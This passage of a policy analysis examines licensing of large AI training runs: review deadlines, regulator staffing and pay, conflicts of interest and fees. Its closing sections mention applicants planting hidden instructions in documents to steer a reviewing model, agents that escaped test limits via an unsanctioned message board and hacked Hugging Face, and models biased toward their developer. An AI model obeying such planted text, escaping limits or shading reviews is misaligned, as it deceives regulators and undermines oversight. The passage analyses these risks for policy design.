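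Until 2014, French law generally treated a request to a public authority as rejected if the authority did not answer within two months. The applicant could then at least challenge the rejection in court. Parliament reversed the general rule to speed up government, but the new law kept exceptions for matters such as national security and public order, and the government exempted hundreds of procedures. Large training runs would fit naturally among those exceptions. When silence counts as refusal, however, an overworked regulator can refuse an application without explaining what is wrong with it, so the developer does not know what to change.

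American export licensing uses the third method. Under BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications*, any case still undecided after 90 days should go to the president. This rule has worked poorly for technology exporters. Two-thirds of the companies in Zheng's survey had licences pending for at least three months, and only 30 per cent thought BIS followed its procedures and timelines to a moderate or great extent. An exporter cannot ship while it waits, so a missed deadline stops the shipment as a refusal would, but the exporter has no decision to appeal. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would require BIS to report how many applications had been pending for 90 days or more, and why.

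Referral to the president cannot work as a general remedy, partly because there would be too many cases. If a tenth of BIS's applications passed the limit, the president would receive about eight a day. Referral is more practical for the largest training runs, because a tenth of 45 applications a year is four or five cases, which a board of cabinet members could decide.

Britain also misses its target of deciding 99 per cent of standard export applications within 60 working days. According to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026), in 2025 it met that time limit for 91 per cent of applications closed in one of its two computer systems and 72 per cent in the other, though the systems measure time differently. Britain's targets and America's legal deadline cannot make up for a shortage of staff able to decide applications.

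The best rule for training runs probably depends on their size and novelty. A small run using a listed method needs only ten hours of review, so automatic approval after 30 days would give the office ample time and carry little risk. A run of 10^26 FLOP should wait for a decision. If the office missed the deadline, the case would go to named senior officials, who would have to explain any further delay.

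### Delay during a halt

Supporters of a halt may regard a slow licensing office as a safe default. MIRI would rather set its thresholds too low than too high, and the same reasoning favours waiting when a reviewer is unsure, because a university can still train its medical model next year, while nobody can recall a dangerous model after its parameters have spread. The financial cost of waiting would also be smaller than under ordinary licensing. The largest run authorities could approve under the MIRI draft, 10^24 FLOP, would take 1,000 H100s about a month, and leaving those chips idle for 62 days would cost about $4 million. A developer would also be less worried about losing its lead, because competitors inside the coalition would face the same restrictions.

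Critics would call the same delay an unannounced ban. An agreement that permits medium-sized runs but leaves the applications undecided prohibits them in practice, without anyone having to defend the prohibition. In a recent parallel, BIS put export applications on hold in February 2025 during a policy review, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). Companies flooded the agency with questions, and it hoped processing would slowly return to normal as political appointees took up their posts. CSIS argues that if the leadership is holding back licences for China, BIS should tell applicants and give them an estimated timeline so that they can at least plan.

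Many applicants under a halt could not wait long. A doctoral student with three years of funding would lose a sixth of it to a six-month review, and a start-up might run out of money. At 2,000 applications a year, an office that decided nothing would accumulate about 1,000 cases in six months. Publishing the backlog by field would help outsiders tell an unannounced ban from a shortage of staff. A shortage would slow most kinds of application, while a hold on one field would leave that field's cases piling up as others moved. The comparison would not settle every dispute, since one field might be harder to review or depend on a single specialist.

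Delay can reduce safety if it leads developers to train without permission. A developer could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks on the few chips that MIRI's proposed agreement allows outside monitored facilities. If permission took 62 days, some developers would not wait for it, and inspectors would lose track of runs that the agreement was meant to bring under supervision. Supporters of a halt therefore have their own reason to want quick decisions on routine applications. They could still reasonably object to automatic approval, because a developer might describe a new method as a listed one and wait for the deadline to pass. The rules could meet that objection by requiring a prompt decision and treating a missed deadline as a refusal that the applicant can appeal, provided the appeals body had enough reviewers of its own.

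## Hiring reviewers and using AI to assist them

Most reviewers of the largest training runs would have to be technical specialists. Of the 5,000 hours assumed for a full safety case, 4,000 go to methods and data, likely capabilities, security and testing. About 180 of the 225 reviewers estimated for a 10^26 threshold would therefore need to understand how developers train and test large models. Governments employ few such people, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do.

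### Public bodies with relevant expertise

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation only test models. The American centre recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
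| Staff | over 140 | about 250 | probably 30 to 80 |
| Technical staff | most of a safety unit of over 40 | over 100 | probably most |
| Funding | €46.5 million | $80 million to $90 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Hiring in late 2026 | about 40 posts planned for 2027 | no technical vacancies | no team hiring |

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave the European staff numbers to a member of the European Parliament who doubted that the office could police the most advanced models, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The news site Forkast puts the total nearer 165. By either count, most of the staff work outside the safety unit. Axel Voss, another member of the parliament, argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles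 are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That article is also the source for the office's funding and for AISI's headcount, which dates from August 2025, when about 90 of AISI's staff were technical. AISI now counts more than 100.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has about 80 people at most. CAISI's $15 million a year would then have paid for 43 people at IFP's full cost per technical employee. A third of that money came from a federal loan that covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the annual allocation at $10 million, which would pay for 29 people at the same rate.

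Together the three bodies probably have between 150 and 200 technical specialists, about as many as one licensing office would need at 10^26. Hiring all of them would leave nobody to do their current work. The American centre alone had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST, its parent agency.

Neither the British nor the American body has technical posts it cannot fill. AISI's *Careers* page lists no open technical roles. Smith (2026) reported in March 2026 that the American centre was inviting AI experts to apply, but by the end of September none of the six teams on NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page was hiring. Money is more likely to constrain the American centre. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests 34 more positions and $27 million for the centre, and FedScoop (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser,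 told a House hearing that the centre could use more resources. Britain, by contrast, has found more money for AISI, with an additional £120 million in the October budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### Pay

| Employer | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, 2025 job postings | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |
| CAISSI, scientists in the 2027 budget request | $144,000 to $169,000 |
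| UK AISI, senior researchers in a 2025 advert | £125,000 to £145,000 ($168,000 to $195,000) |
| Leading AI companies, technical staff | often over $1 million |

The figures for the EU office and AI companies come from Transformer. The British ones come from an advert reposted on IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* page, which shows that AISI pays more than civil service scales allow by adding a "technical talent allowance" to a base salary of £68,770. The allowance makes up more than half of the top package. AISI also pays 28.97 per cent of base salary into a pension, worth about £20,000 a year.

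American rules allow much higher salaries than the budget request proposes. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, which calls that a fraction of what companies offer even to median AI talent. The request's salaries for scientists are 13 to 26 per cent below the $195,200 that IFP used as a midpoint for technical staff, and IFP thought senior researchers would need more than that.

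A regulator could afford to pay much better. An extra $500,000 a year for each of 180 specialists would cost $90 million, or $2 million for each of 45 applications. That is a little over 1 per cent of the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP. But those officials would earn more than the US president, and few legislatures would approve such salaries. S. 5616 would have exempted up to 50 appointees from the ordinary pay rules, fewer than a third of the specialists needed.

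Pay matters less at low thresholds. Most applications would need only a ten-hour check of documents against a list, which people with experience in compliance or export licensing could learn to do. In its latest recruitment call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission seeks paralegals with two years of relevant experience to manage files, track deadlines and make a first review of evidence. A licensing office could hire many such people and keep its few specialists for applications that use unfamiliar methods.

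### Brussels and London compared

The EU AI Office and AISI started within a year of each other and compete for many of the same people. They differ mainly in their hiring rules.

Recruits to the AI Office must be EU citizens and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language. Candidates for the 2027 posts had to register in a central database and express interest by 8 September 2026, and must pass a multiple-choice test before the Commission can recruit them. The first contract lasts a year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. Transformer reports that hiring takes several months, that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, and that informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities slows it further. In autumn 2025 the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed in December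 2024.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Candidates submit a CV and a short statement, then go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. CAISI employs only US citizens, so its nationality rules are closer to those in Brussels.

Security vetting makes the British rules stricter in practice. Many posts need a clearance that usually requires two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. The senior research post in the 2025 advert required the lower clearance and a willingness to seek the highest. A specialist who had just arrived from California could join AISI but would probably have to do less sensitive work for a while. Reviewers of large training runs would see model security plans and perhaps intelligence on foreign developers, so the residence requirements would affect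 more of the staff at a licensing office than at AISI.

Defenders of the AI Office make some good points. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that its salaries would be good in almost any other sector. Virkkunen pointed to help from the EU's cybersecurity agency and to legal powers that AISI lacks. Since August 2026, the office has been able to compel developers to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. The office has well over 100 responsibilities, and much of its staff works on matters such as research funding, while AISI concentrates on advanced AI.

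Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, attributes its growth to a design that freed it from much of the government's bureaucracy and let it act like a start-up. AISI also began with more than twice as much money as the AI Office, so it is hard to tell how much each advantage contributed. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, which suggests that these differences matter to specialists. AISI has trouble keeping people too. The chief scientist and research director quoted on its recruitment page no longer hold those posts.

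The six-year limit on European contracts would be a particular handicap for licensing, because reviewers get faster as they come to know a developer. The office would lose much of that advantage when their contracts ended.

### Conflicts of interest

Most people who have trained the largest models did so at the companies a regulator would review. AISI's leaders include people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the American centre, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Such people know where a training plan is likely to be weak, but they may also own shares in an applicant, have friends there, or hope to go back.

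The usual remedy is to keep reviewers off cases that involve a former employer, and a large office could do this fairly easily. If half of the 180 specialists came in equal numbers from six developers, 15 could not work on any given developer's cases, leaving 165 who could. The rule is harder to apply in a narrow field, where an office might have three experts, all from the same company. It is hardest to apply to the director, who would miss some of the year's most important decisions by standing aside from every case involving one leading developer.

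Moves from public bodies to AI companies cause as much concern as moves the other way. In 2026 Matt Clifford, chair of the British public research funder ARIA, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information and whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve. A licensing office would need firm answers to both questions because it would hold every major developer's unreleased training plans. Barring staff from working for applicants for a year or two after they leave would help, but the ban would deter some of the people the office most wants to hire unless it paid them for that time.

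A reviewer's past employer can also become a political liability. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the American centre. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. According to ABC News, officials at the centre have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could politicise the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

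### How fast a regulator can grow

BIS's office for technology supply chains is a useful precedent because it was new, technical and part of an existing agency. BIS created it in fiscal 2022 and allocated it 104 positions in fiscal 2023. GAO found that the bureau's 52 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2024 were spread evenly across licensing, enforcement and the new office. The office had therefore filled between about 87 and 95 of its posts within two years, depending on whether "evenly" refers to numbers or rates. The office issued a final rule restricting Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles in January 2025.

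The EU AI Office started larger than AISI but has grown more slowly. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Commission planned for the office to have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024. Transformer counted more than 125 in autumn 2025, and Virkkunen confirmed more than 140 only in 2026, about two years after the planned date. AISI, launched in 2023, reached about 250 staff in roughly two years.

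| Precedent | Technical or total staff gained a year | Years to reach the 10^26 office's needs |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical staff | 45 | 4 (for 180 specialists) |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | 20 | 9 (for 180 specialists) |
| AISI, all staff | 125 | 4 (for 500 people) |
| BIS supply chain office, all staff | 45 | 11 (for 500 people) |

These are straight-line projections, and a government that treated licensing as urgent could do better. Part of the slowness comes from budgets rather than recruitment. NIST (2024) asked for 44 more AI positions and $47.7 million in March 2024, but between fiscal 2025 and 2026 its AI work as a whole grew by only 12 positions, from 81 to 93. Even once funded, new positions supply less than a full year of work each in their first year. In its 2027 request, NIST assumes that its 34 new positions will supply only 25 full-time equivalents that year.

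The table matters most for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose pause would last until a new department was fully staffed. If full staffing meant 500 people, the pause would last about four years at AISI's hiring pace and more than a decade at the BIS office's.

Governments can start sooner. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS used emergency money to create 57 temporary posts, and within two years it had moved 56 of them into vacant permanent positions. Other agencies could lend staff, but IFP considers this piecemeal and insufficient even for a limited version of the American centre. A legislature could also delay the licensing requirement. The EU gave its AI Office about two years between opening and full enforcement powers. At AISI's hiring pace, that would be enough time to hire half of the specialists needed at 10^26.

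### Charging applicants

Fees would spare a licensing office some of these budget problems. At the NRC's full hourly rate, 45 reviews of 5,000 hours each would bring in $76 million a year, or 43 per cent of the $175 million cost of a 500-person agency. To cover the agency's full cost, the average fee would have to be $3.9 million. That is less than the FDA's fee for a new drug application with clinical data, and about 2 per cent of the cost of the training run.

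Five or six companies would pay nearly all the fees. If one of six stopped training at this scale, the agency would lose about $29 million, the full cost of 83 employees. Managers might therefore hesitate to refuse or delay a major developer's application. The agency could reduce this risk by charging companies when they apply, whatever the outcome, and by keeping a reserve. Better still, fees could go to the treasury while the legislature set the budget separately, so that losing an applicant would not directly reduce the agency's funding.

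Governments already rely on the same companies for resources. Britain is putting £100 million into a national AI biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the American testing centre more money. A regulator should not need the companies it licenses to lobby for its budget, even if they may sincerely want a competent evaluator.

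Public funding has its own risks. The American centre depends on appropriations, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. A fee fixed in statute would at least make it harder for a hostile government to underfund the office.

Application fees could not pay for a halt of the kind MIRI proposes. The estimated office of about 110 people would cost $38.5 million a year, not counting inspectors. With 2,000 applications a year, each fee would have to be about $19,000, which is more than the $17,000 it costs to train a model at the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The halt would also exclude the only applicants rich enough to pay such fees, so taxpayers would have to cover most of the cost.

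### What AI could take over

If hiring is slow, the regulator will want AI to do part of the reviewing. The best-known recent claim that AI helps with this comes from Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer. Graham reports that she said in June 2026 that AI was shortening licensing reviews, while the agency continued to test how far automated tools could improve its work.

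The claim is about months saved, but a regulator short of staff needs to save working hours. In the Kemmerer reactor review, the NRC cut the planned time by three times the percentage it cut the planned resources. It had several other reasons for working faster, so AI could account for anything from most of either saving to almost none. A proper test would give the same application to two teams, one with AI and one without, and compare the hours they spent and the faults they missed.

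Some tasks in a training review look well suited to AI. It could compare an applicant's code with the code from the last licensed run and search trillions of tokens for rare subjects such as virology. It could also do much of the reading in model tests. IFP notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly, reached an answer by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

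AI would help less with judging whether a company will keep its promises and whether its guards and locks are adequate, and with deciding what conditions a licence should impose. The next table assumes that AI reduces only the hours for methods and data, monitoring and testing, which make up 3,100 of the 5,000 hours.

| Reduction in those hours | Hours per safety case | Reviewers at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
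| None | 5,000 | 225 |
| Half | 3,450 | 155 |
| 90% | 2,210 | 99 |
| All | 1,900 | 86 |

Using AI to halve review hours seems plausible within a few years, but a cut of 90 per cent would require the office to accept most of the AI's findings without checking them. At low thresholds the gain is also limited because one application in 20 uses an unfamiliar method and would still need 300 hours. If AI shortened the document check for the rest from ten hours to two, the average for runs below 10^24 would fall only from about 25 hours to 17.

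None of this would shorten the wait for a senior official's signature.

### Relying on the applicants' own models

The most capable models belong to the companies that would be applying for licences. A model's assessments might be biased towards its developer, through deliberate training or by accident. The regulator could guard against that by using a rival's model, but unless it ran the model on its own computers, a competitor's servers would process the applicant's confidential plans.

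An applicant could also try to manipulate the reviewing model by hiding instructions in the documents it submits that tell the model to overlook a problem. CAISSI's agent security team studies this kind of attack, known as agent hijacking. Human reviewers can miss faults too, but they aren't vulnerable to this attack.

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face. An office that gave similar agents access to every developer's security plans would be taking a considerable risk. It might also lose its tools without warning. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and an office that had built its procedures around either model could have had its work interrupted by another part of the same government.

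Running an openly downloadable model on the regulator's own computers would solve the problems of confidentiality and access, though the model would be somewhat less capable. It would still share blind spots with other models, because developers train their models on much the same text with similar methods. A reviewing model may therefore miss a danger for the same reason that the applicant's engineers, who use such models every day, missed it, and a second model might well miss it too.

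The office could measure part of this risk by planting faults in old applications. If the AI found all of 100 planted faults, the office could be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 3 per cent of faults like those. The test doesn't measure whether the AI would find dangers that nobody has thought to plant, which are the main worry in a run of 10^26 FLOP. So for the largest runs, AI should search and sort while people make the judgements. For document checks, where the list of approved methods is fixed and a mistake matters less, the office could let AI handle most cases and have staff recheck a sample.

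### More applications

Developers will have the same AI tools as reviewers, and a system that can check an application in minutes can probably draft one just as quickly. If AI halved the review time per application but doubled the number of applications, the office would need as many reviewers as before.

This should matter little at 10^26, where the supply of chips limits the number of runs and paperwork is a trivial part of the cost, but it could matter a great deal at 10^22. A small laboratory that now has to choose one training plan before it applies could submit ten variants and decide later which to use. The number of applications could then be several times the middle estimate of 7,000. Applications would probably get longer too, since an extra thousand pages would take the developer almost no work. A modest fee for each application, or a limit on how many a developer can have pending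 at once, would discourage developers from applying for runs they don't firmly intend to start.
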